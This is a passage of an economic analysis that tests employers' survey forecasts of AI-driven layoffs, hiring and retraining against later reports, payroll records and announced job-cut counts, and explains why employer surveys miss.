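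In percentage points, the gap between plans and later reports was largest for retraining, at about 19 for service firms in the first year and 33 for manufacturers. Proportionally, service firms' layoff plans were much less accurate. In the first year, the share of service firms reporting layoffs was about a twelfth of the share that had planned them, and in the second year it was under a third. For retraining and reduced hiring, the reported share was at least 60% of the planned share.

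Firms also misjudged whom they would hire. In 2024, most of the extra jobs they planned required only a high school diploma. In 2025, the firms that had hired because of AI said they had mainly hired people with college degrees, and the firms that had cut back on hiring had mainly done so in jobs that require a degree.

A naive forecast that assumed each August that the past six months' figures would repeat would have been more accurate than most of the service firms' plans. Its layoff forecast would have been off by nine points in the first year and three in the second, compared with 11 and nine for the plans. It would also have been closer on retraining in both years, on extra hiring in the first year and on reduced hiring in the second. Extra hiring in the second year is too close to call. However, the naive forecast has an unfair advantage because it compares AI users with AI users over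 the same half of the year, and the plans don't.

### The layoff plans against Manski's bound

Manski's bound is a more lenient test because its minimum is only half the share of firms that say yes, which is 6% for the 2024 layoff plans and 6.5% for the 2025 plans. The reported shares, 1% and 4%, are below these minimums, so the layoff plans failed the test in both years, if we ignore that the periods don't match.

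All other plans by service firms passed. For example, nearly a quarter of these firms expected to reduce hiring, so at least about 12% had to report doing so, and about 15% did. Manufacturers' retraining plans failed in the first year, when 14% reported retraining and the minimum was 23.5%. Their plans for extra hiring failed in the second year, when the minimum was 5% and none reported any.

These percentages represent very few firms. Each monthly survey goes to roughly 200 executives, according to Newsday. If 200 service firms had answered in 2024, about 64 would have been planning to use AI, and the 12% would be about eight of those. On the same assumption, the 1% in 2025 would be one firm out of 80, and the 4% in 2026 would be about five out of 122.

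Chance could therefore explain some of the shortfall. If the true share had been 6% in 2025, a sample of 80 firms would include no more than one with layoffs about 4% of the time. If it had been 6.5% in 2026, a sample of 122 would include five or fewer about 19% of the time. Chance is a fairly unlikely explanation for the 2025 result but a plausible one for the 2026 result. The 4% and 19% probabilities are probably too low, since the 12% and 13% also come from small samples.

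The manufacturing figures are weaker still, because they may come from only 15 or 30 firms. One and seven firms out of 15, or two and 14 out of 30, would produce the reported figures of 7% and 47%. The share of manufacturers that expected extra hiring in 2024 matched the share that reported it, at 7%, but that may be only one or two companies.

### Planners and users are different firms

The New York Fed asked firms planning to use AI about future workforce changes and firms using AI about past ones, so the plans and the results come from different groups of firms. The number of firms using AI grew quickly between surveys, and this alone can make accurate plans look wrong.

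The share of firms retraining staff could fall from nearly half of those planning to use AI to just over a third of those using it a year later, even if every firm kept to its plan. In August 2025, 44 of every 100 service firms planned to use AI within six months, and nearly half of those, about 21, expected to retrain staff. A year later, 61 of every 100 were using AI. If all 44 had followed their plans, the other 17 had started using AI without having planned to do so within six months. If none of those 17 retrained anyone, 21 of the 61 users, or 34%, would have retrained staff, which is about what the New York Fed found.

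The next table applies the same calculation to the other changes. It shows the percentage of users that would have reported each change if every plan had come true and the unexpected adopters had changed nothing. It uses 24% for "nearly a quarter", 48% for "nearly half" and 34% for "just over a third". The results depend on the assumption that all the 2025 percentages refer to firms planning to use AI.

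| Service firms | If 2024 plans came true | Reported, 2025 | If 2025 plans came true | Reported, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layoffs | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Reduced hiring | not asked | 12 | 17 | 15 |
| Extra hiring | 15 | 11 | 7 to 11 | 13 |
| Retraining | 42 | 34 | 35 | 34 |

The plans' accuracy clearly differed between layoffs, hiring and retraining. After this adjustment, the 2025 plans for retraining and reduced hiring were nearly accurate, and slightly more firms hired extra people than had planned to. Layoff plans were still more than double what firms later reported. In the first year, all the plans were too high, but only the layoff plans were nearly ten times too high.

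The adjustment probably overstates how many of the planners retrained people, since some of the unexpected adopters probably did so too. It also lowers Manski's minimum for layoffs from 6.5% to about 4.7%, close to the 4% reported in 2026. With about 122 firms, the remaining difference is about one firm.

Many of the firms that planned to use AI, and forecast its effect on their staff, had not used it in the past six months. In 2024 only about three-quarters of the firms using AI planned to use it in the next six months, according to the New York Fed. Of every 100 service firms, 25 had used AI recently and 32 planned to use it. If the same three-quarters applied to service firms, about 19 of the 32 that planned to use AI had used it recently and 13, or around four in ten, had not.

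### The wrong half-year and a changed question

Each August's results also cover the previous six months, while the prior August's plans were for the six months before that. A firm that laid people off in November 2025, as planned, would have correctly answered in August 2026 that it had made no layoffs in the past six months.

The half-year that the survey doesn't cover could matter more than a simple delay, because it includes the end of the calendar year, when many companies set budgets and decide on staffing. If firms concentrate their layoffs around then, an August survey will miss them every time. Asking the same questions each February would have settled whether they do, but the list of topics in the New York Fed's *Regional Business Surveys* shows that the bank used its extra questions in February 2025 and February 2026 to ask about costs and prices instead.

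The definition of "using AI" also changed. In 2024 the bank asked about AI that helped to produce goods or services, with examples such as machine learning, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office procedures). In 2025 it asked about AI in the business process more generally, with examples such as marketing and searching for information, but excluded firms that used AI only for search. A firm that automates its invoicing is more likely to cut jobs than one that drafts advertisements with a chatbot. If the new wording brought in more light users, the share reporting layoffs would fall even if no firm had changed its behaviour.

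The survey's answer options also changed. In 2024, a service firm that had reduced its staff because of AI could report this only as a layoff. From 2025 it could also say that it had hired fewer people, and 12% of AI users did. Some of the 10% that reported layoffs in 2024 may have meant that they had not replaced people who left, which would partly explain the drop from 10% to 1%. The change can't explain the second miss, because firms already had both options in 2025 and 13% still expected layoffs.

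The bank publishes totals and does not match each firm's plan with that firm's result, and the firms that answer can change from year to year. The published figures therefore can't show whether any firm planned layoffs and then reduced hiring instead. In the first year, 12% of firms expected layoffs, and the same share later reported reduced hiring. Some firms may have found it easier to leave posts empty than to dismiss people, much as German firms cut their hiring plans first after interest-rate surprises.

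### PwC's chief executives

PwC's annual survey of chief executives avoids two of these problems. In October and November 2023, PwC asked 4,702 chief executives how generative AI would affect their company over the next 12 months, and a year later it asked 4,701 about the past 12 months. The periods match almost exactly, and PwC asked chief executives whether or not their companies used AI. It did not follow the same people, so readers can still compare only the totals.

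In PwC's *27th Annual Global CEO Survey*, 25% of CEOs expected generative AI to reduce their headcount by at least 5% in 2024. In the *28th Annual Global CEO Survey*, 13% said generative AI had reduced headcount, 17% said it had increased headcount, and 65% said it had made little or no difference.

| Effect of generative AI | Expected for 2024 | Reported for 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More efficient use of employees' time | 64% | 56% |
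| Higher profitability | 46% | 34% |
| Higher revenue | 41% | 32% |
| Lower headcount | 25% | 13% |

PwC published the first three comparisons in one chart and called the predictions "slightly optimistic". It left out headcount, the least accurate forecast in proportional terms. About half as many chief executives reported job cuts as had expected them. For each of the other three effects, the share reporting it was roughly three-quarters or more of the share that had expected it.

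The 13% that reported reductions is just above Manski's minimum of 12.5%. But the later report does not give the size a reduction had to be to count. If the 13% includes cuts of less than 5%, the share that made cuts of the forecast size was smaller and may have been below the minimum. The 17% that reported higher headcount can't be checked against a forecast, because the earlier report gives only the share expecting a decrease.

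Some industries' forecasts were much less accurate than others. Media and entertainment companies were the most likely to expect cuts, at 32%, followed by banks and insurers at 28% each. Insurance, retail, and pharmaceuticals and life sciences had the highest share reporting cuts, at 16%. Insurers were therefore right to expect to be among the most affected, but they overestimated how many of them would cut staff. In media, the share reporting cuts was at most half the forecast. Among pharmaceutical companies, 20% had expected cuts, below the average of 25%, and their forecast was the most accurate of the industries named here.

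### McKinsey's yearly survey

McKinsey's comparison is more recent, so it covers AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own. In *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025), 32% of 1,993 respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year, 43% expected no change and 13% expected an increase. A year later, 14% reported a reduction and two-thirds reported little or no change (McKinsey, *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026).

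This is the same kind of overestimate as PwC's, with fewer than half the expected reductions. It also fails Manski's test, since a forecast of 32% implies an outcome of at least 16%. With samples of this size, falling two points short of that minimum is probably not due to chance alone, although rounding could account for part of the gap.

The forecast and reporting periods nearly match. McKinsey collected the forecasts in June and July 2025 and the results between 4 May and 8 June 2026, about two months before the forecast year ended. If firms cut jobs at a steady pace, two more months would add only a little to the 14%, but the results would not include any wave of cuts in June and July 2026.

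A bigger weakness is that McKinsey did not restrict its survey to people who decide on staffing. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) break down the answers of the 1,490 respondents who use AI in their own jobs, a group that includes 654 top executives, 217 midlevel managers and 195 people who manage nobody. An employee without access to staffing plans may expect cuts because of the news, and may not know a year later whether a colleague's post stayed empty because of AI. The published totals don't separate the executives' forecasts from everyone else's, so it is unclear how much of the forecasting error came from employers.

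Despite the previous year's overestimate, the share of respondents expecting AI to reduce their workforce over the next year rose from 32% to 39% in 2026. Scaling the 39% by the previous year's ratio of reported to expected reductions gives about 17%, while assuming that the latest result repeats gives 14%. The ratio comes from only one year, and it could lower the forecast too much if AI systems are more capable and more widely used. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents had risen from 27% to 40%.

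### Texas firms

The Dallas Fed has asked Texas firms about AI and their need for workers several times since April 2024. In that first round, 10% of AI users said it had reduced their need for workers, according to Cañas and Kerr's *Texas firms using AI report little impact on employment*. Firms still planning to use AI were more likely to expect reductions than AI users were to report them, and the gap was widest among small firms and manufacturers.

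Cañas and Kerr suggest three explanations. Planners may hope for more than AI delivers, the effect on jobs may take several years to appear, or early adopters may be a different kind of firm. One small manufacturer supported the first explanation, commenting that AI was harder to implement and had less impact than it had expected.

Later survey rounds offer a rough check on the planners' forecasts, unlike a comparison of planners with users at one moment. The planners meant to start within 12 months, so many should have become users by the middle of 2025. If their expectations had been right, the share of users needing fewer workers should have risen. The May edition of the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2025), which asked only about generative AI, put that share at 8.3%. The December edition of *Special Questions* (2025) put it at 8% for all AI, and *Special Questions* (2026) put it at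 10% in May 2026.

The share of AI-using firms that needed fewer workers because of AI has therefore stayed at about 10% for two years, which is evidence against the accuracy of firms' plans. But AI users rose from 38% of the firms surveyed in April 2024 to two-thirds in May 2026, so the firms that needed fewer workers because of AI rose from about 4% of all respondents to about 7%. For forecasting total employment, this rise matters more than the flat share among AI users. A firm can also report needing fewer workers without having laid anyone off.

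By 2026 the difference between planners and users had reversed. Just under 30% of users expected AI to reduce their need for workers over the next few years, compared with 13% of the firms planning to adopt it. Users had apparently not learned from experience to expect small effects, even though only a third as many had seen a reduction so far as expected one. The planners' figure comes from only about 55 firms, though that is more than in May 2025, when one of 16 planners expected a reduction.

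Nobody can check the 30% forecast yet, because "the next few years" has no end date. If the share reaches 30% in 2029, readers could disagree about whether that was soon enough for the forecast to count as accurate. The New York Fed's six-month question and the 12-month questions from PwC and McKinsey set deadlines, so forecasts made in response to them can be proved wrong.

Another 12-month forecast can be checked in 2027. In S&P Global's survey of purchasing managers, businesses put the effect of AI on their workforce at a balance of −5 over the past year and expect −2 over the next. They expect a smaller effect than they have just experienced, while McKinsey's respondents forecast a much larger one. No comparable pair of forecast and result has been found from the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources.

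## Executives' current forecasts of AI job cuts and the employment records

The New York Fed, PwC and McKinsey mostly asked whether AI would change a workforce, and asked only roughly by how much. Two research teams have since asked senior executives for the size of the change, which can be converted into a number of jobs. It is too early to check either team's forecasts, but payroll records and layoff counts give some idea of what happened before the executives answered and in the year since.

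### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives said how AI had affected the number of employees at their own firm over the past three years and what effect they expected over the next three.

The researchers added these questions to four existing panels between November 2025 and January 2026. The American panel is the Survey of Business Uncertainty, whose ordinary hiring forecasts have real but limited predictive value. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University run the other three. Staff recruit American and British executives by telephone to confirm their identities, and nobody is paid for answering. Paid online surveys of senior managers can attract impostors, who made up as many as 80% of respondents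 in one study the researchers cite. The panels still miss some employers. The British one covers only businesses with ten or more employees, according to Davis's earlier account of the project.

| | Firms reporting no effect, past three years | Average effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect, next three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% |
| Britain | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% |
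| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | smaller than in the US and Britain |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | smaller than in the US and Britain |
| All four | over 90% | about zero | −0.7% |

Executives did not type in these percentages. They chose one of five answers: a rise of more than 5%, a smaller rise, no effect, a cut of less than 5%, or a larger cut. The researchers counted the small changes as 2.5% and the large ones as 7.5%. For the next three years, 18% expected a small cut, 8% a large one and 63% no effect, which leaves about 11% expecting a rise. The cuts contribute

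18% × −2.5 + 8% × −7.5 = −1.05%,

and the rises bring the average back to about −0.7%.

The result depends heavily on the 7.5%, because "more than 5%" has no upper limit. The same survey answers would give a forecast of −1.3% if the executives who chose "more than 5%" expected an average cut of 15%, or about −0.4% if those who expected a small cut were thinking of 1%.

The four-country average of −0.7% would be somewhat worse if it were weighted by jobs. Larger employers count for more within each country except Australia, but the average weights each country by its number of responses, and only about a sixth of those came from the United States. The researchers convert the 0.7% into 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028. But the United States has roughly 135 million private-sector jobs, so a 1.2% cut there alone would be 1.6 million, and adding Britain brings the total to about 2 million.

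The forecast covers only existing firms, so it leaves out jobs at companies that AI helps to create. It also leaves out any hiring that follows if higher productivity makes people richer and they spend more.

The simplest naive forecast is that the next three years will repeat the last three, when AI's effect on employment was about zero. Executives clearly rejected that forecast, and they have become more pessimistic. In early 2025, British firms told the Bank of England that they expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8%. Less than a year later, they expected a cut of 1.4%. The researchers planned to repeat the survey twice a year from 2026, but no later results appear to be public.

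In December 2025, about 3,000 American employees answered the same questions as the executives and predicted, on average, that AI would raise employment at their employer by 0.5% over three years. American executives predicted a 1.2% decrease, a difference of 1.7 points. The abstract instead uses the −0.7% forecast for all executives, which includes those outside the US. Employees probably know less than executives about staffing plans. The survey also included only people who had worked for pay in the previous week, so it missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

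### What 44% of finance chiefs said

At about the same time, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Most belonged to a panel that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The others came from professional associations and Duke's alumni.

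The researchers asked firms which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half said none, 6% were unsure, and 44% described at least one. That 44% may include firms that don't plan to cut jobs, because an executive who writes "data entry" may expect the clerk to do other work instead.

Few of the firms that had named a replaceable role expected to shrink, judging by their answers to a separate question about total employment. On average, they expected a change of −0.55% in 2026. The smallest cut that executives could choose was 1% to 5%, which the researchers counted as 3%. If none of these firms expected growth, at most about 18% of them could have chosen any cut. That would be about eight of every 100 firms surveyed, compared with the 44 that had named a replaceable role.

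Suppose each of those 100 firms has 100 workers. Eight firms lose three workers each, or 24 in total. The 50 firms that saw no replaceable roles expect AI to increase their employment by 0.22%, which adds 11 jobs. The net loss is 13 jobs out of 10,000, or 0.13%, close to the 0.1% that the researchers report for the average firm in their sample.

The forecast cut is larger for the whole economy, at 0.37% or about 502,000 jobs, because big companies expect the losses. Firms with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller firms expected slight growth. These large firms are only 22% of the sample, but they count for much more when answers are weighted by employment.

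The 502,000 is far less precise than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 78,000 to 925,000, and that covers only sampling error. By industry, the forecasts were:

| Sector | Expected change due to AI, 2026 | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | −1.20% | −111,000 |
| High-skill services | −0.51% | −272,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services | −0.12% | −62,000 |

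Only the first two are statistically distinguishable from zero.

The forecast American cut of 0.37% in one year is close to the other survey's 1.2% over three years, which averages 0.4% a year. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it isn't strong evidence that either forecast is right, because the Atlanta Fed helps run both surveys, and the executives answered in the same few weeks and had presumably read the same news.

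The finance chiefs expected a clearer change in the kind of work people do. On average, they expected the share of their workforce in routine clerical jobs to fall by 0.76 percentage points in 2026 and 2.19 points by 2028, with skilled technical jobs making up part of the difference. A follow-up in early 2026 covered total employment in 2028, and about half of the finance chiefs expected AI to cause no job losses at their company in either 2026 or 2028.

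### German firms and the ifo surveys

German employers were more pessimistic, though they were asked a different question. The ifo Institute's *A Quarter of Companies in Germany Expect Job Cuts* (2025) found that 27.1% of firms expected AI to lead to job cuts within five years, while 5.2% expected it to add jobs. Firms that expected cuts thought they would lose about 8% of their jobs on average.

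If all firms were the same size, those cuts would equal about 2.2% of jobs (27.1% × 8%), or around 0.4% a year. That is similar to the American forecasts, but German executives in the Bundesbank's panel expected smaller cuts than American ones. The longer period covered here may explain some of the difference. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, said AI would take a few years to have measurable effects on the labour market. If so, most of the cuts would come after a three-year forecast ends.

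Around half of German companies considered AI job cuts possible by June 2026, according to Euro Security's *AI is transforming workforce planning* (2026), a trade-press summary of a newer ifo survey. Managers can consider cuts possible without expecting them, so this does not mean that the share expecting cuts had doubled in a year.

Firms may also lower pay instead of cutting jobs. German companies that use AI expect it to reduce wages, especially for workers with less than five years' experience, according to the OECD's *German Companies Anticipate AI-Driven Wage Declines* (2026), another summary of ifo surveys. If that happens, headcounts will understate AI's effect on junior staff.

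### What payroll and register data show

All of these figures depend on managers' judgments about which job changes are due to AI. Researchers can avoid relying on those judgments by using records that employers keep for other reasons to compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it cannot.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, is the best-known American study of this kind and uses records from the payroll company ADP. Yotzov and colleagues summarise it as finding that generative AI reduced the relative employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations by 16%. The estimate allows for shocks to individual firms, such as a company losing a big customer and stopping all hiring, which affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike and should not count as effects of AI.

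The 16% is a relative decline, so it can't be converted directly into a number of jobs. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. The relative decline is 16% if the first group falls to 84 and the second stays at 100, but also if the first stays at 100 and the second grows to 119. In the second case nobody has lost a job, although young people in exposed occupations have missed out on growth.

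Even if the whole 16% were lost jobs, the effect on total employment would be small. If young workers in the most exposed occupations made up 2% of all employees (an assumption for illustration), total employment would fall by about 0.3%.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) estimates the effect of AI chatbots on earnings and employment in Denmark. As of 2024, the effects were near zero for both individual workers and whole workplaces.

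The two results don't necessarily conflict. The American effect appeared in a narrow age group within certain occupations, so it could disappear in a workplace average. The studies also cover different countries and dates. But the Danish result makes it harder to argue that chatbots had already caused broad job losses by 2024.

Two other studies fit the same pattern of small overall effects and larger effects in particular kinds of work. Baslandze and colleagues cite Gimbel and colleagues (2025), who found no discernible shift in the mix of American occupations since the release of ChatGPT. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) estimate that ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50% and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24%. Freelancers are not employees, so a company that stops buying translations from them can truthfully report that AI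 has had no effect on its headcount.

These studies can't test the executives' forecasts, because they all cover a period before the forecasts began. More recent evidence seems consistent with the studies' findings. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), published in December by the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, summarized several studies as finding no mass unemployment from AI so far, more cuts at large adopters, and a bigger effect on people early in their careers. The finance chiefs had also expected large firms to make the cuts.

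### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The most up-to-date figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give.

Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, to AI, as CFi.CN reports from the same count. That was 160% more than the 54,694 attributed to AI a year earlier, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

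The monthly numbers vary widely because a few large announcements dominate them. According to CME Group (2026), AI accounted for 38,579 cuts in May, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together made up over 40% of the eleven-month total. Extrapolating from October would have wrongly suggested that AI layoffs were almost over.

Cuts that employers announce in 2026 may take place years later, or not at all. CME Group warns that the count does not separate layoffs due soon from those due later. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that the consumer-goods makers and insurers now citing AI were tying it to "long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

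The count probably misses more than it wrongly includes. It leaves out unannounced layoffs, posts left empty when someone leaves, hires that firms decide not to make, and any jobs that AI creates. The missing hires may be the largest omission. In a Bank of England survey, British firms that expected AI to reduce their staff attributed about two-thirds of the expected reduction to hiring fewer people.

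The count of 142,393 is little more than a quarter of the 502,000 that the finance chiefs forecast, but the two figures could be consistent. If American firms also made two-thirds of their cuts by hiring less, only about 167,000 of the 502,000 would come from existing staff leaving, which nearly matches the count. This comparison is too rough to show that they agree, because it applies a British ratio to American firms, compares announcements with a net change in jobs, and starts from a forecast that could be as low as 78,000 or as high as 925,000.

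### How hard a 0.7% effect is to see

If a firm has 100 workers and 30 leave each year, it decides about 90 times in three years whether to replace someone. A 0.7% effect means that, on average, it leaves less than one of those posts empty because of AI, which even the manager who made the decisions might not notice.

A 0.7% cut to 135 million US jobs would be 945,000 jobs, or about 26,000 a month over three years. American employers hire roughly 5 million people a month, so AI would have to prevent about one hire in 190. Forecasts of monthly job growth are regularly off by more than 26,000. *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in November 2026, a miss of 96,000, or nearly four times the monthly AI effect.

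Monthly noise tends to cancel out over three years, while a steady loss of 26,000 jobs a month adds up. It remains difficult to know how many jobs there would have been without AI. To distinguish a 0.7% cut from no effect with the usual confidence, an economist would need to estimate employment growth without AI with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points a year. No forecaster can be that precise when interest rates, immigration and trade policy are changing.

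Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't removes the shocks common to both groups. It requires a lot of firms, though, because individual firms' employment varies so much. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

firms per group = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the effect and *s* is the standard deviation of growth across firms. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the conventional 5% significance level. Firms in the Atlanta Fed's survey typically missed their one-year forecasts by about 15 points, so 25 points is a reasonable guess for *s* over three years. If *d* is 0.7, the formula gives 20,000 firms per group, or 40,000 in total. Most surveys, including this one of 6,000 executives, are too small for that, but a national payroll database could be large enough.

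Yotzov and colleagues found that AI users tend to be larger, more productive and better-paying than other firms. Such firms might well have grown at a different rate even without AI, and more data would not solve this problem. A difference of a quarter of a percentage point a year would be enough to hide the whole effect or to create a false one.

In Britain, a rise in National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, also makes it harder to tell which job cuts are due to AI. Employment growth had weakened sharply at firms that cut staff after the rise, according to the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025). Higher labour costs also give firms a reason to automate, so a restaurant chain that replaces cashiers with an AI ordering system may be responding to the tax. British hospitality firms are among those expecting the largest job cuts from AI, at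 1.8% over three years.

An effect is much easier to detect when it is concentrated in a small share of workers. If the whole 0.7% cut fell on 5% of workers, their number would shrink by 14%. With the same spread, the formula gives only 50 firms per group. The true figure would be higher, because employment fluctuates more in small groups of workers than in whole firms, but still far below 20,000. This is why payroll studies could find an effect among young people in exposed jobs long before anyone could find one in total employment.

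### Do the records contradict the executives?

Employment records are mostly consistent with what executives report about AI's past effects on jobs. The near-zero effects in Denmark fit well with the 95% of German executives and 89% of American ones who reported no change. The American layoff count is also similar in size to the executives' estimate. Their average of −0.09% over three years is about 120,000 jobs. Employers had attributed 71,683 announced cuts to AI by November 2025, counting from 2023, when Challenger began tracking that reason. However, both figures rely on employers' own attribution, so they could share the same error.

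The result for young American workers is harder to reconcile with the executives' answers. If it reflects a loss of around 0.3% of all jobs, as in the example above, that loss is about three times what executives reported. Firms may have hired fewer juniors and more experienced people, leaving the total unchanged, in which case both the payroll data and the executives were right. Executives may also not know why a department stopped recruiting graduates. Or the payroll study may attribute to AI a fall that had other causes, such as a slump in hiring for exposed occupations across many firms. Data on the ages and occupations of each firm's new hires, matched to its executive's answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

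The disagreement over the future can't be settled yet, but each forecast has a date:

| Forecast | Due | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US finance chiefs: −0.37% in 2026, and −1.2% in finance | Early 2027 | Finance firms report an average cut well below 0.8% |
| British executives, early 2025: −0.8% | Early 2028 | British firms still report a cut of about 0.1% |
| Executives in four countries: −0.7% | November 2028 to January 2029 | Fewer than 13% report a cut |
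| German firms (ifo): 27.1% expect cuts | Mid-2030 | Fewer than 13.6% have made them |

The finance sector is a better test for 2026 than the national total. The interval around the national forecast almost reaches zero, so even a result of −0.1% could not refute it. The interval for finance runs from −0.8% to −1.6%, so a result near zero would fall outside it. The 13% and 13.6% figures are Manski's minimums, each half the share of firms that expected a cut.

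Surveys before late 2028 will need careful reading because the question about the past always covers three years. In November 2026 it will cover the period since November 2023, and two of those years came before the forecast. Executives reported almost no effect in that earlier period, so most of any new effect should be recent. If the forecast cuts came at a steady pace, American firms would report about −0.4% by late 2026 and −0.8% by late 2027. If they still reported about −0.1% in late 2027, almost all of the forecast 1.2% cut would have to happen in the final year.

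These tests would all compare managers' forecasts with managers' later judgements. Payroll and tax records up to the end of 2028 would provide an independent check, probably in 2029 or 2030, but a weak one if the forecast is about right. A study that estimated a cut of 0.5%, give or take one percentage point, would be compatible with the executives' 0.7% and also with no effect. The records could much more easily show that the executives had forecast too small a cut. The same study would detect a 4% reduction in employment due to AI, which would be over 5 million jobs in the United States alone.

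## Why employers' answers miss

In most of the comparisons so far, employers expected a technology to change their workforce more than they later said it had. Overconfidence and the habit of assuming recent trends will continue explain part of this gap. The rest depends on who completes the survey, which firms don't respond, how researchers word the question, and what a respondent might gain from a particular answer. Some of these errors make forecasts too high and others make them too low, and researchers have measured only some of them. Even an honest, well-informed forecast will be wrong if the firm later changes its plans.

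### Who fills in the form

In the 1950s the Illinois labour department usually addressed its employment forms to a personnel manager or an assistant, and occasionally to a production manager or vice-president. Ferber noted that someone more junior, such as a clerk, often signed them. The department's analysts believed that clerks always consulted a superior, but had no firm evidence.

A clerk can look up the current headcount but may not know that the directors plan to close a production line. The safe answer is then "no change", which underestimates both growth and cuts. This could be one reason Illinois employers so often gave the same number for two months ahead and for four, but nobody tested this by comparing the clerks' forecasts with their managers'.

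Ferber compared two kinds of manager in the same industries, using forecasts of freight shipments that the railways collected from firms' traffic managers. The traffic managers' forecasts accounted for 75% of the variation in the employment forecasts in the car industry, but 7% in food. People in different departments may therefore have quite different expectations, although the two surveys covered different firms, and a food company can ship more without hiring anyone.

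Today's central-bank panels survey people in more senior roles, who know their firm's plans but often have little experience of AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 28% of the executives they surveyed did not use AI at work, another 41% used it for up to an hour a week, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. An executive who occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot could easily overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the firm's call centre.

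In Britain, the share of executives who did not use AI fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year, while British firms came to expect larger job cuts from it. Executives may expect more from AI once they have tried it. But this comparison covers only two dates, and the tools improved between them. The researchers asked the same people about their AI use and their forecasts, so they could test this by comparing the forecasts of heavy users with those of non-users.

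Executives may also generalise from their own experience. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, in a survey of nearly 4,000 workers by the research firm Great Place to Work, 82% of executives said their company provided AI tools that helped them do their job better, compared with 38% of staff who manage nobody. Both groups could be right if executives get better tools. An executive who assumes that everyone has those tools will overestimate how much work AI is already doing. Consistent with this, American employees are much more optimistic than executives about AI's effect on jobs.

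An easy remedy is to record each respondent's job title and later check whose forecasts were most accurate. A better one is to question two people at the same firm, such as the finance chief and the head of the department that will use the technology. No published test of this kind has been found for AI.

### Which firms never answer

Between 2014 and 2018, about 42% of the executives the Atlanta Fed's recruiters reached by telephone agreed to join the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Altig and colleagues report that 62% of those who joined answered at least once, and that about 43% of continuing members reply in any given month. So for every 100 executives reached, about 26 answered at least once and roughly 11 to 18 answer in a typical month, depending on whether "continuing members" includes people who joined but never replied.

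These response rates are high for a voluntary survey of busy people, but nonresponse can still bias the results if the firms that don't reply differ from those that do. For example, if 10% of all executives expect AI to reduce their staff, and these executives are twice as likely to reply as the rest, they will make up about 18% of the answers.

Nobody has shown that firms interested in AI are more likely to answer surveys about it. The Atlanta Fed's panel is partly protected from this bias because its members signed up to answer general questions about sales and staff. A one-off survey advertised as being about AI lacks that protection. Researchers could measure the bias by phoning a sample of the firms that didn't respond and asking them a single question.

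These surveys underrepresent small firms. The Illinois department left out firms with fewer than 25 workers, or fewer than 65 around Chicago. In the Atlanta Fed's panel, firms with fewer than 20 employees account for a much smaller share of jobs than they do in the economy. The panel also has too many manufacturers of durable goods and too few hospitals, restaurants and hotels.

Surveys that over-represent large firms probably overstate the job losses employers expect from AI, because American finance chiefs at large firms expected AI to cut jobs while those at smaller firms expected slight job growth. Weighting the answers by firm size and industry corrects most of this bias, but not the part caused by differences between the small firms that reply and those that don't.

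The best evidence that missing firms do little to skew the results comes from overall employment growth. Yotzov and colleagues compared about ten years of answers from the American and British panels with official figures, and the panels' employment growth closely followed that of the private sector, even through the pandemic. This suggests the panels track total employment well, but an AI effect of less than 1% over three years is too small for such a comparison to test.

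### Firms that open and close

Employer surveys can miss job changes that happen when new firms replace old ones, because they can't include firms that don't exist yet or get results from firms that have closed. Suppose 100 accounting firms with ten workers each expect AI to have no effect on their headcount. Over three years, ten of them lose their clients to ten new firms that use AI and need only six workers each. The other 90 still employ ten people each, as they predicted, but total employment has fallen from 1,000 to 960.

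Employment in the trade has fallen from 1,000 to 960, or 4%, although all the surviving firms forecast correctly. A follow-up survey of those 90 firms would show no effect from AI. If 20 new firms had opened instead of ten, employment would have risen to 1,020, and the survey would have missed the gain.

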